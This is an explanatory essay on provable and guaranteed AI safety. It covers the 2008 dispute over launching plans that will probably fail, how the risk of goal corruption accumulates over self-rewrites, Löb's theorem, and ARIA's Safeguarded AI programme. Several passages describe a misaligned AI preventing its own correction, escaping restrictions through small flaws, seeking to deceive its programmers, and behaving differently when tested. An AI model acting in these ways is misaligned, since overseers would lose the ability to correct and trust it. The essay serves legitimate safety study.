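# Provable safety and the chance of success: when a plan that will probably fail counts as a safety design

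## The 2008 dispute and the terms it used

Provable safety is a standard for artificial intelligence (AI). Before switching on a very powerful system, its builders must show, by something close to mathematical proof, that it will not cause a catastrophe. How much sense this standard makes depends partly on whether a catastrophe is coming anyway. If one is, a plan that will probably fail may still be the best available. People who agree about the danger have disagreed for almost two decades over whether anyone should call such a plan safe or carry it out.

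Most of the positions appear briefly in a 2008 essay and the comments under it. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) looked back at designs for a thinking machine that he had proposed in 1997. Late in 2002 he had realised that those designs, so far as they were coherent enough to do anything, would have killed him and everybody else. It struck him that he had allowed for the risk of a fundamental mistake and argued for tolerating it, but his arguments would have protected nobody. Running the best of the available projects would not have helped either. He compared the situation to walking on ground that may hide a landmine, where the many clever arguments for stepping on an unchecked spot sound less clever after an explosion. He concluded that, in his ignorance, he could have been saved only by refusing to take another step until he knew "positively that the ground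 is safe".

Yudkowsky posted the essay on 30 September 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog where he had been writing about reasoning and AI. In 2000 he had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

### What Legg and Nesov answered

Shane Legg, a machine-learning researcher who finished a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence that year, thought the policy risky. As he understood it, Yudkowsky meant to find an extremely robust solution to the safety problem before building a powerful machine. Legg expected anyone who worked without a concrete design to miss important things. He also expected somebody else to build a powerful machine before the safety problem was solved. Most of the AI researchers he talked to considered the subject of safety "nuts", and he did not think it would be hard to build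 something safer than they would. If somebody was going to set off a superintelligent machine, he preferred "a machine that will only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would. His aim was to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI" (artificial general intelligence), because that machine was likely to be the one that mattered.

Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, sided with Yudkowsky. He wrote that someone who has a plan and knows it has some chance of success, say above 1%, already has a design for a safe superintelligence, though maybe not a very good one: "It's 'provably' safe, with 1% chance." He added that this person should go ahead if doom is otherwise 99.9% probable. Nesov was not attached to any method and would support whatever turned out to lead to a good future, even clusters of superintelligent lobsters.

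In the same comment, Nesov argued more harshly that trying one's best on somebody's nearly finished machine is worthless unless it produces a real chance of success, one that the builders know about and do not merely hope for. He compared the task to finding a 150-bit cryptographic key. A person who has the first 100 bits gains nothing by finding 10 more at the last minute, because 40 are still missing. He thought adding "safety measures" to a design at a late stage was useless in the same way.

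Legg complained that Nesov was repeating slogans and asked for one concrete case in which Nesov would rather not maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI. Nesov gave none. He answered that safety is a very small target and that a machine slightly off the mark misses it completely, so nobody can make a given machine safer without solving the whole problem. He did grant that if the leading team agreed to halt its launch and let safety researchers work the problem through, their effort would be worthwhile. Yudkowsky had earlier made the same point by comparing the problem to a pass-fail exam that is not marked on a curve and that a candidate fails by running out of time.

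Legg and Nesov agreed that a real 1% chance is better than a 0.1% chance, but they disagreed about the odds of each approach. Legg believed that ordinary care with whichever machine came first would give some chance of survival. Nesov believed that it would give practically none, and that the odds of finding a full solution in time were poor but still better.

Legg had suggested that an organisation such as Yudkowsky's should back several promising teams, develop general ideas about safety in the background and, once a team made serious progress, concentrate on making one design as safe as possible. He went on to work on AGI himself, founding the AI laboratory DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought it in 2014. According to Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026), he is now Chief AGI Scientist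 at Google DeepMind and leads its technical AGI safety teams. In September 2026 he launched an institute to explore the deployment of AGI and warned that AI must not advance faster than the controls on it, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. He also stood by his forecast of a 50% chance of a "minimal" AGI by 2028.

### The vocabulary

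An AGI is an AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. CNA reports that Google DeepMind defines it similarly, as a system with the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. The commenters of 2008 often switched between the two terms without saying so, because many of them expected the first AGI to become a superintelligence soon after it began to run.

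Friendly AI, a name in use from about 2000 to 2013, means a superintelligence whose goals are reliably good for people. The capital letter marks a technical term that does not refer to a pleasant manner. The term's requirements were disputed. The commenter Tim Tyler complained that hundreds of posts had discussed Friendly AI without explaining it. Another commenter, Caledonian, wanted a formal definition before he would take Yudkowsky's warnings seriously. Yudkowsky referred them to his proposal of "coherent extrapolated volition", in which the machine would first work out what people would want if they were better informed and had thought the arguments through, and then be guided by the result.

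Success means that the first superintelligence leaves humanity alive with a good future. Doom means human extinction, or a permanent loss of nearly all the value the future could have held. On the pass-fail view, these are the only two outcomes. Tyler objected that outcomes fall on a continuous range, with many futures of middling worth between the two, and that treating the problem as pass-fail could cause serious trouble if it wasn't.

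To launch is to run a system or carry out a plan that nobody can undo if it fails. The baseline chance is the probability of success if nobody launches the plan under discussion. It accounts for everything else that might happen, such as rivals launching something worse, governments stopping them, or the same builders returning with a better plan. A baseline chance of 0.1% is the same as a 99.9% chance of doom without the plan.

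### Why nobody expected a second attempt

Engineers usually learn from failures. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* reminded one reader, Brandon Reinhart, of the early criticality accidents in atomic-bomb research, in which someone put one brick too many on the pile. Accidents on that scale left colleagues alive to change the procedure, but the 2008 argument rested on the assumption that a failed superintelligence would leave no one able to do so.

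Doug S., another commenter, gave the usual reason. The machine to worry about is the first AI able to program an AI smarter than itself. That AI programs a smarter one, and so on, until physics and the available resources set a limit. At some point the system becomes more capable than the people who would have to correct it. If its goals are wrong, it has both a reason to prevent correction and the means to do so. People in the field call a very fast version of this process a "hard takeoff", in which ability rises from around the human level to far above it before anyone can intervene.

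Several readers doubted parts of the argument. A commenter named Pinprick asked why the builders could not simply install a roll-back system and restore an earlier state when something went wrong. Roll-back works only while somebody is still able to trigger it. Pete pointed out that people could cut the machine's power or blow it up, and he thought an AI able to survive such measures was far beyond anything the first builders could produce. Nesov answered such proposals by saying that any restriction would have small flaws, and that a system with the wrong goals would get out through them.

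The commenter homunq disputed that the process would be fast. He expected a series of machines with IQs of 10, 20, 30 and so on, each requiring research into how to keep it stable. He thought it would take a long time to get from 100, where the machines begin to help, to 500, where people stop understanding them. On that view, builders would have many small accidents before they could cause a fatal one. Nick Tarleton asked him how confident he was that a hard takeoff would not happen. This was the right question, because the problem remains if there is even a moderate chance of one.

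Weeks later, in November 2008, the economist Robin Hanson began a long exchange of blog posts with Yudkowsky on the matter, and the two debated it in person in 2011. The same year, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned the hard takeoff in a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published. He expected teams of people and computers to surpass human ability in any given field before computers did so alone. He thought this would also hold for the study of intelligence, and that new tools might therefore make the Singularity Institute's early work obsolete before an AGI existed.

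The chance of eventual success depends heavily on whether failure is final. Suppose that a plan has a 1% chance of success and that failure does no lasting harm. A hundred independent attempts would then have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>) of producing at least one success. If the first failure is final, the chance stays at 1%.

### Three questions in one claim

Nesov's claim about the 1% plan joins together three matters on which a person can hold separate views.

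The word "provably" concerns the evidence builders must be able to show before anyone relies on their plan. Samantha Atkins asked Yudkowsky whether he really believed that a human being could ever be 100% certain of a design. He replied that certainty was not the aim. He wanted a precise statement of what Friendliness means in the system and a mathematical proof, probably computer-assisted, that the system has this property when it starts, assuming the transistors behave as they should. He also wanted a formal account of how the system decides when it modifies itself, including the condition it will try to prove before each change. He added that any lower standard would not force people to think about the problem at all. In later terms, a formal specification is a mathematical statement of what a system must or must not do, and a formal proof is a machine-checkable derivation that a model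 of the system meets the specification.

The "1%" raises the question of how likely success must be. In the thread, the commenter pdf23ds asked whether Yudkowsky would press the start button at 99.9% or 99.99%, and whether Atkins would be satisfied with 90% or 99%. Yudkowsky replied by describing the proof and did not give a number. The standard could be absolute or comparative. Under an absolute standard, a plan passes only if its chance of catastrophe is below a fixed limit, whatever the alternatives are. Under a comparative standard, a plan passes if its chance of success is higher than the baseline, even if both are low.

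The instruction to go ahead when the alternative is 99.9% doom is about choosing between options. Builders usually have several, since they can launch now, continue their research, wait, or help another team. Legg's rule was to make whichever machine comes first as safe as possible. Yvain, another commenter, asked how much safety research is enough. He wanted to know when going full speed ahead has a better expected result than continuing to study, given that careless competitors may finish first in the meantime. Yudkowsky preferred to ignore the competitors and think only about the problem.

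Someone may insist on strict evidence and still accept a 1% chance of success, as Nesov did. Others may accept informal evidence but refuse to launch unless that chance is at least 99.99%.

### One per cent against a tenth of one per cent

With Nesov's numbers, the chance that the plan succeeds if its builders launch it is *p* = 1%, and the baseline chance is *b* = 0.1%.

If the builders in a thousand worlds like this one all hold back, on average one world comes through and 999 meet with doom. If they all launch, on average ten come through and 990 do not. Launching multiplies the chance of success by ten, but raises it by only 0.9 percentage points, and in 99 worlds out of 100 the builders will have switched on the machine that ended their world. All three descriptions are accurate, but people who hear only one tend to judge the plan differently depending on which one they hear.

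The verdict depends on the baseline chance, *b*. If *b* were 50%, the same launch would reduce the surviving worlds from 500 to ten. Nesov saw this, and wrote that if he knew doing nothing would lead to a good outcome, it would count as a provably Friendly plan and he would adopt it.

The case is simpler than a real decision. It assumes that both probabilities are known, that all successes are equally good and all dooms equally bad, and that the builders have no better time to act. The figures are hypothetical. Nesov himself thought a design known to have a 1% chance of success would be "a very strange situation", and expected that people who understood the problem well enough to know such a number would more likely find a solution they could trust to 99%.

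## Why proof was asked for: small errors that add up

The Singularity Institute expected an early AI to become a superintelligence by rewriting its own program, perhaps a billion times. Any rewrite could damage the part of the program that holds the AI's goals. The Institute therefore wanted the AI to prove, before each change, that the change would preserve its goals. This is a narrower requirement than proving that nothing bad can happen, but people on both sides of the dispute often confused the two.

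### Goertzel's reading and the reply

Ben Goertzel led OpenCog, an open-source project to build an AGI. The Singularity Institute had helped to fund it in 2008, and for a time he held the title of director of research there. In October 2010 he published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, after many commenters on his blog had warned that his project would kill everybody if it succeeded. One of them told him that going ahead without being 100% sure of safety amounted to committing the Holocaust.

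Goertzel defined the Scary Idea as the claim that progress toward advanced AGI without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI" will very probably end the human race. He had found no clear argument for it in print, so he assembled one from four premises:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values would probably drift away from them.
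- A hard takeoff is fairly likely once an AGI reaches a certain level.
- A hard takeoff that starts from anything other than a provably Friendly design will probably produce a system that does not respect people's right to exist.

He thought the first premise reasonably plausible and doubted the other three.

He also complained that people rarely explained the word "provably". A mathematical proof applies to the real world only through assumptions, so he guessed that a provably safe AGI was one whose safety follows from mathematics and assumptions that some responsible party finds reasonable. He doubted that anyone could build one. Physicists revise the laws of physics from time to time, and a revision could make the proof irrelevant. Nobody knows how to turn "safety" into a precise mathematical goal. He also strongly suspected that any highly intelligent system running on realistic hardware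 would be partly unpredictable. He thought his own GOLEM design might lead to provable safety, but it needed far too much computing power. He proposed building early-stage AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, and studying their ethics by experiment. People could then decide whether to go further, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone.

*Ben Goertzel* (2010), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, drew attention to the essay. A reader replied that Goertzel had misunderstood who was supposed to do the proving. The AI would prove to itself that a modification preserved its values. The designers would not have to prove that the AI was harmless, but they would have to understand values and intelligence well enough to know what they were building. The reader compared them to programmers who look for the conceptual mistake behind a bug instead of patching the line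 where it appears.

The reply answers some of Goertzel's objections, but it is too broad. In 2008 Yudkowsky asked for a proof that the system is Friendly when it starts, as well as a rule for later changes. Goertzel's point that nobody can state safety mathematically applies fully to that proof. Proofs about rewrites can only ensure that later versions keep the first version's goals, whether those are good or bad.

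In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), a post introducing a draft paper on his research with Marcello Herreshoff, Yudkowsky explained why he sought proof. He wanted to make sure that each self-modification did not add a significant, independent chance of catastrophe, rather than to achieve "some chimera of absolute safety-feeling".

### How the risk accumulates

Suppose that each rewrite has a probability *e* of corrupting the goals, and that each failure is independent of the others. The chance that the goals survive *n* rewrites is

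(1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>,

which is close to exp(−*en*) when *e* is small. If *e* is one in a million, the goals have about a 37% chance of surviving a million rewrites and about a 0.0045% chance of surviving ten million. To keep the total risk over a billion rewrites to 1%, the AI would need an *e* of about one in a hundred billion.

Testing could hardly establish such a rate, because the AI would need about 300 billion trials without a failure to be 95% confident of it. Yudkowsky therefore thought statistical tests, such as an average score on a set of problems, were unsuitable for changes that could affect how the AI represents or interprets its goals.

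If the AI never stops rewriting itself, the requirement is stricter still. Let the risks of successive rewrites be *e*<sub>1</sub>, *e*<sub>2</sub>, *e*<sub>3</sub> and so on, all below 1. The AI's goals have a nonzero chance of surviving every rewrite only if the sum *e*<sub>1</sub> + *e*<sub>2</sub> + *e*<sub>3</sub> + … is finite. A constant risk, however small, makes the sum infinite. If the first rewrite carries a risk of 0.1% and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the sum is 0.2%, and the goals have about a 99.8% chance of surviving every rewrite.

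An AI will also eventually lose its goals if the risk from each rewrite shrinks too slowly. For example, if the *k*th rewrite carries a risk of 0.1% divided by *k*, the sum of the risks grows without limit. But it grows so slowly that the AI still has about a 98% chance of keeping its goals after a billion rewrites. So if the AI will stop rewriting itself at some point, the sum over endless rewrites doesn't need to be finite, as long as the total stays small until the AI stops.

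Proof was attractive because its errors do not accumulate this way. If the axioms are true and the AI checks its proofs correctly, the millionth rewrite is as safe as the first. If an axiom is false, the same mistake affects every rewrite, so the AI runs that risk only once. The table uses invented figures to compare an informal method that has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing at each rewrite with a proof method that has a 5% chance of resting on a false axiom and otherwise never fails.

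| Rewrites | Survival with independent errors | Survival with one shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.0% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 90.5% | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 36.8% | 95% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0045% | 95% |

The proof method becomes safer than the informal one only after about 51,000 rewrites, so the argument for proof depends on the AI rewriting itself very many times. Yudkowsky limited the argument further, to certain kinds of self-modification during some stages of development. At least at first, he expected the rewriting to take place inside a computer chip, which is deterministic enough that exact reasoning about it might be possible.

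### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff then tried to describe an AI that could use proofs to approve its own successors, and ran into a logical problem. They called such agents "tiling" agents because each one approves the construction of a very similar agent, like tiles in a repeating pattern.

Take an AI that acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms *T*, that the action serves its goal. It considers building a more capable successor that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule. It cannot work out in advance everything the successor will do, since it would then have no need of a more capable one. So it has to reason in general terms:

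1. The successor will act only if it has proved from *T* that the action serves the goal.
2. Whatever the successor proves from *T* is true.
3. Therefore every action the successor takes will serve the goal.

The AI cannot prove the second step. Martin Löb's 1955 theorem applies to formal systems that contain enough arithmetic to describe their own proofs. If such a system proves "if there is a proof of *P*, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*. An AI that could prove the second step for every statement could prove it for "0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it could then prove that 0 = 1. Its axioms would be contradictory, which would let it prove any action safe.

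The AI can still trust a successor that reasons from weaker axioms, but *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that every agent in the sequence must then use a weaker theory than its predecessor. If the first AI starts with a basic theory and a hundred layers of added axioms, each asserting that everything below it is sound, the sequence can continue for a hundred handovers, losing one layer each time, and then it has to stop.

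Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle in their simplified setting. Their extension to agents that reason with probabilities was very crude, and they left open what rule such agents should use to approve changes to themselves. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggested barring the second agent from acting, so that it only proves theorems for the first. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

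Later work took two directions. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) showed that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about their own reasoning, and proposed two logics that avoid the problem. The second direction was to give up certainty. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would preserve their properties. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketched basic results about whether agents that maximise expected utility preserve their properties. They studied several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it received its evidence.

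Proof was meant to stop small risks from adding up over many rewrites, but they can add up again if an AI accepts new code that it only believes is probably safe. An AI that is 99.9% sure of each new piece of code separately has only an even chance of keeping its goals through about 700 rewrites. If its 0.1% doubt is instead about the axioms that all its successors will share, that doubt counts only once.

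Critics also doubted that the logical model was very relevant to real AI. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* observed that AI's recent successes had come from statistical learning instead of logic. It added that proofs about the environment rest on arbitrary assumptions about probability and are therefore no more reliable than statistical calculations.

A commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* asked why anyone should prefer Yudkowsky's model to one based on the Chinese economy, or on a chess program that adjusts how it evaluates positions. The commenter argued that if there were ten billion equally plausible models of a future AI, work on one of them would almost certainly be wasted. Yudkowsky replied that an exact model, even a wrong one, lets people say precisely what it cannot do. His post drew a comparison with chess, where someone who cannot say how to play perfectly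 with infinite computing power is confused about the game. Knowing how is still very far from building Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He admitted that nobody could be certain the comparison held.

### Whether the errors really add up

The formula is sound, but its conclusion depends on how *e* behaves and on how large *n* becomes.

The failures may be correlated. Suppose the builders think there is a 90% chance that their informal method never fails and a 10% chance that it fails once in 100,000 rewrites. The average risk per rewrite is still one in a million, but the chance of surviving ten million rewrites is 90%, compared with 0.0045% if the failures were independent. Nearly all the danger lies in having chosen a bad method at the start. This property made proof attractive, and informal methods can have it too. The risk per rewrite may also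 fall as the AI gets better at checking its work, perhaps fast enough to keep the sum of the risks finite over endless rewrites, although a more complicated program gives it more to check.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that digital error correction would make accidental errors in stored information about goals extremely unlikely. Error correction would not help if the rewritten program interpreted intact information differently, which was one of Yudkowsky's worries.

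Suppose that another check catches 99% of the harmful rewrites before they do damage. With the original rate of one in a million, the chance of surviving ten million rewrites rises to about 90%, but over a billion it falls back to 0.0045%. The check also has to happen before the AI's goals change or come from outside the AI. Peter Salib, who has argued that AIs will not want to improve themselves, points out that a successor with changed goals would want to keep them and would not go back. He is unsure whether an AI could foresee the change just in time and stop.

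Finally, the AI might rarely rewrite itself. If it wants to preserve its goals and knows its checks are imperfect, it has a reason to make few changes. If each rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, 10,000 rewrites carry a total risk of only about 1%. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined an AI with fixed algorithms for thinking and deciding, in which only the beliefs could change. But the commenter also saw a weakness in this design, since a goal has meaning only in terms of beliefs. If learning something new can change what the goal means, an AI that never changes its code still risks a change in its goal whenever it learns.

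### Heuristic safety

By January 2013 the argument had shifted to what the Institute should work on. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a post that Kaj Sotala co-wrote, recommended pursuing "heuristic" safety alongside the theory. This meant imperfect, practical safeguards for the messy systems that other people were building, such as ways to confine an AI before it became too powerful.

The post's main reason was the one Legg had given in 2008: a team that did not wait for a perfect theory would probably finish first, so somebody had to make that team's machine safer. The proof might also be wrong, and a real implementation would involve compromises that the proof did not cover, so even the Institute's design would need the same safeguards. And if takeoff were slow, people could use early AGIs to help with safety research.

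Sotala and his co-author preferred a 40% chance of achieving "only a 40% promise of safety" to a 10% chance of complete safety. Multiplying their figures gives a 16% chance of safety for the first strategy and 10% for the second. They conceded that the Institute's plan could be right, even with very poor odds, if a hard takeoff was certain to follow soon after the first AGI. But they did not think anyone knew that, and they wrote that an intuitive estimate of 99% really means 70%.

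Yudkowsky replied in the comments that his position had been misdescribed. He repeated that if each modification carried any independent chance of failure, failure would be nearly certain over a billion modifications. This is too strong, since a one-in-a-trillion risk per modification would add up to only 0.1%, but he knew of no heuristic nearly that reliable. He thought that plans whose inventors gave them a 40% chance of success had almost none. He advised people to isolate one part of the problem and find a solution they could know to be correct.

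He did see some use for safeguards such as tripwires, which would halt the AI if it began looking for ways to deceive its programmers. They could warn the builders early enough to abandon an unsafe approach. He objected to builders who would fix the immediate fault and then declare the AI back on track.

Another commenter defended using several imperfect layers because an AI is less likely to get through two barriers than one. A third expected a superhuman AI to find a single weakness that defeated all of them. If three barriers each fail one time in ten, all three will fail one time in a thousand if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if the same trick defeats them all. Correlation between failures therefore weakens a set of barriers, although it makes a long series of rewrites safer.

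## What today's guaranteed-safety programmes set out to prove

In 2008 Yudkowsky wanted a proof about an AI's goals. The main programmes of the 2020s aim instead to prove things about the AI's outputs, such as a piece of code, an order for DNA or an instruction to a power station. A trusted checker examines each output before anyone uses it, so an AI whose goals nobody understands could still do useful work. Because the checker is a fixed program, the problem with Löb's theorem arises only if somebody wants the checker to approve its own replacement.

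### Code that carries its own proof

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research proposed that powerful computers should run only programs that come with a proof of safety.

These programmes built on proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in the 1990s. A program comes with a formal proof that it meets a specification, and the receiving computer checks the proof before running the program. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length, but checking one is easy. A checker for MetaMath, a library of formal mathematics, takes about 300 lines of code. People therefore need to understand only the specification and the checker, and can let an AI they do not trust write the program and its proof.

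Producing such a program takes four steps:

1. An AI discovers the necessary knowledge and algorithms, usually by training a neural network.
2. People write the specification, with an AI's help.
3. An AI writes code to do the job.
4. An AI finds a proof that the code meets the specification.

Tegmark and Omohundro thought large neural networks were too messy inside to verify easily. They wanted networks to learn how to do a task and conventional code to carry it out. A language model could write out what it had learned as a program, or researchers could extract the program through mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network works internally. They conceded that having the model write the program might require AGI, and that by then it could be too late.

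Chips would be built to run only code with a valid proof, and devices such as drones and DNA synthesisers would check each action against a specification before taking it. A device that detected tampering would erase its cryptographic keys. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to protect nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, followed by the chips that run AI and the factories that make them. They also suggested chips that need a steady supply of digital tokens, so that a regulator could stop an AI by withholding the tokens. These measures require a worldwide standard, because chips without the proof check would run any code.

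A valid proof of this kind shows that, within the formal model, the program meets its specification on every possible input, including inputs that a superintelligence has chosen to defeat it.

Tegmark and Omohundro argued that provable safety is probably the only way to avoid existential catastrophe. They relied on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. If a safety property has no proof, some situation consistent with the axioms violates it, and a sufficiently powerful AGI may find and exploit that situation.

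Failure to find a safety proof is a reason for suspicion, but the theorem does not establish that there is a flaw. The axioms may describe the real machine loosely, in which case the violation they allow may be physically impossible. A proof may also exist but be too long for anyone to find. The argument also applies only to guarantees. A method that left a 5% chance of doom would guarantee nothing, but it would be far better for people who otherwise faced a 99.9% chance.

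### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a broader approach that also allows for probabilities. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Under the paper's definition, a guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI itself.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. Engineers can write one by hand for a controlled setting such as an aircraft's controls. In more complicated settings, an AI might have to learn the model from data, and human experts would then audit it. The most ambitious goal is to prove that the model is a faithful simplification of the laws of physics. The model should also represent its own uncertainty, including uncertainty that can't be given a probability. For example, it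 can specify a range of possible human behaviour instead of an exact prediction, and the verifier must then show that the system is safe across the whole range.

The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks specifications from none at all, through hand-written rules for a few simple properties, to a complete account of everything people might want in every situation. Specifications include acceptable levels of risk, which society should ideally settle by collective deliberation.

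The verifier takes the AI's output, the model and the specification, and returns a guarantee. Its strength can vary a great deal.

| Guarantee | What it establishes, if the world model is right | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The system never violates the specification | Nothing within the model |
| Sound probability bound | The chance of a violation is no higher than a stated figure | A risk up to that figure |
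| Convergence at a known rate | The search has covered a known share of the possibilities | The share it has not covered |
| Convergence in the limit | The search would cover everything if it ran forever | How far it has got so far |

Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need one of the first three, but their definition also allows the fourth. Readers can therefore infer little about the size of the remaining risk from the phrase "guaranteed safe" alone.

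Under this scheme, Nesov's 1% plan could have a quantitative guarantee, because a proof that it fails with a probability of at most 99% would be a sound probability bound. The plan would still fail any specification with a reasonable limit on risk. Dalrymple and colleagues thus take a flexible view of what counts as proof while keeping an absolute standard for safety.

Errors in the world model can also add up over many steps, as errors in rewrites do. If the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least 99% over ten steps and 90.5% over a hundred. One remedy is to approve a system only for a short period and verify it again before it continues. Another is to monitor it while it runs and hand control to a simpler backup system if events stop matching the model.

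Dalrymple and colleagues want to keep testing, but they doubt that testing alone can give enough confidence. OpenAI's evaluators examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of it. A million safe miles are evidence of a self-driving car's failure rate only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. An AI might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

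### A machine that must not print a listed pathogen

Both groups use DNA synthesis as an example, and a simplified version makes it easier to see what a proof covers. In this version, a machine prints DNA to order. Each order is a string of the letters A, C, G and T, and *L* is a list of sequences from dangerous pathogens. The specification is that the machine never prints an order containing a sequence in *L*.

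The program starts at the first letter of the order and compares the letters from that point on with every sequence on the list. If it finds a match, it rejects the order. Otherwise it moves along one letter and repeats the comparison. It prints only after reaching the end.

The proof is by induction. Suppose that no listed sequence begins at any of the first *i* positions. At the next position the program either finds a match and refuses, or finds none, in which case no listed sequence begins at any of the first *i* + 1 positions. If the program reaches the end, no listed sequence begins anywhere in the order, so the specification holds.

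The proof covers all of the roughly 10<sup>3010</sup> possible sequences of 5,000 letters, of which testing could cover only a tiny fraction. But the proof covers only the first line of this table.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The program refuses every order that contains a listed sequence | Proved |
| The chip runs the program as written | Assumed, unless engineers prove it from a model of the chip |
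| The printer makes the sequence in the order and nothing else | Assumed, on the basis of chemistry |
| Nobody has altered the list or bypassed the program | Assumed, with some support from tamper detection |
| The list contains every dangerous sequence | Assumed |
| Nobody comes to harm from the DNA that the machine prints | Outside the specification |

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a more ambitious machine that would reject any sequence someone could use to make a pathogen or a toxic substance, even if the sequence was not on a list. The world model would relate molecular structure to disease, and the verifier would have to show that the risk from each order stayed below a cautious limit.

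That guarantee would be much more valuable but much less certain, because it depends on a theory of which molecules cause disease, whereas the simple machine only has to compare letters. If the theory misses a way that a molecule can hurt people, the stated risk leaves it out.

### ARIA's change of plan

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public research funder. David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, designed the programme and was its first director. The programme grew out of ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI*, which said that testing would be too unreliable to certify systems that can exploit situations beyond human experience.

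ARIA's original plan, from early 2024, was to put powerful AI behind a "gatekeeper" that would let an output through only with a mathematical guarantee. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only this way. As of April 2025, nine teams were to develop ways to apply such guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One Oxford team worked on AI that coordinates electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the British power grid. Grid operators had not adopted this kind of AI because nobody could give them safety guarantees for it.

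Then AI improved faster than Dalrymple had expected. ARIA had set aside £18 million for a team to train AI in the skills the gatekeeper needed, but it cancelled the competition for that money shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he would probably have chosen no winner, because he now expected ordinary commercial models to acquire many of those skills soon. ARIA put the money into software tools for writing and checking proofs instead.

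ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of work on physical systems such as power grids. The gatekeeper was meant to be a safer way to release powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, that plan assumed that dangerous AI might not become openly available, which turned out to be false. The programme's applications now focus on cybersecurity.

In May 2026 the new director, Nora Ammann, published a revised plan. In *Safeguarded AI*, she judged that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, and shifted the programme towards making society more resilient. Dalrymple, now its technical adviser, had already told The Guardian in January that the science needed to make advanced AI reliable would probably not arrive in time, according to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*. He said the next best thing was to control and limit the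 damage.

The change to ARIA's portfolio in August 2026 was administrative by comparison. ARIA moved the work from its "Mathematics for Safe AI" area to a wider one, "Trust Everything, Everywhere". ARIA says in a note on the page for the founding document, Dalrymple (2023), that the old remit continues in full and that the move affected no active funding. Under Ammann's plan, the programme ends in late 2027.

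ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. More teams can apply through a rolling call on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page to build security software with machine-checked proofs of its most important properties. They will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each finished system. ARIA planned £10 million for a rolling call that covers this programme and Scaling Trust.

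The results that ARIA highlights are still preparatory. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of how the chains work, and begun developing products with companies. This work is useful, but it does not test whether a gatekeeper can hold back a powerful AI. The cybersecurity projects will not test that either, unless the work on containing agents goes that far. If they succeed, they will make important systems harder for both people and AIs to attack.

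### Objections from the physical world

Critics of formal verification usually accept the mathematics but doubt that it can prove enough about the world outside the computer. Their first doubt is about the world model, because physics, chemistry and biology do not have complete sets of symbolic rules from which anyone could derive what a new molecule will do to a human body.

Goertzel worries that a revision of physics could make a safety proof irrelevant, and *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats this worry in arguing that nobody could prove a system safe even if someone managed to build a safe one. Defenders have a fair answer. They reply that the fundamental physics of everyday life is already known, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that quantum gravity, for example, appears irrelevant to present AI systems. A specification can also forbid a system to enter conditions in which current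 theories might fail.

Even if the fundamental laws are complete, the harder part of the objection remains, because nobody can calculate the behaviour of a cell from them. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibre, friction and semiconductors, fill the gaps with measurements, and add large safety margins for effects they cannot model well. A proof that ran from particle physics to human health would need all these steps to fit together, with a known error at each one.

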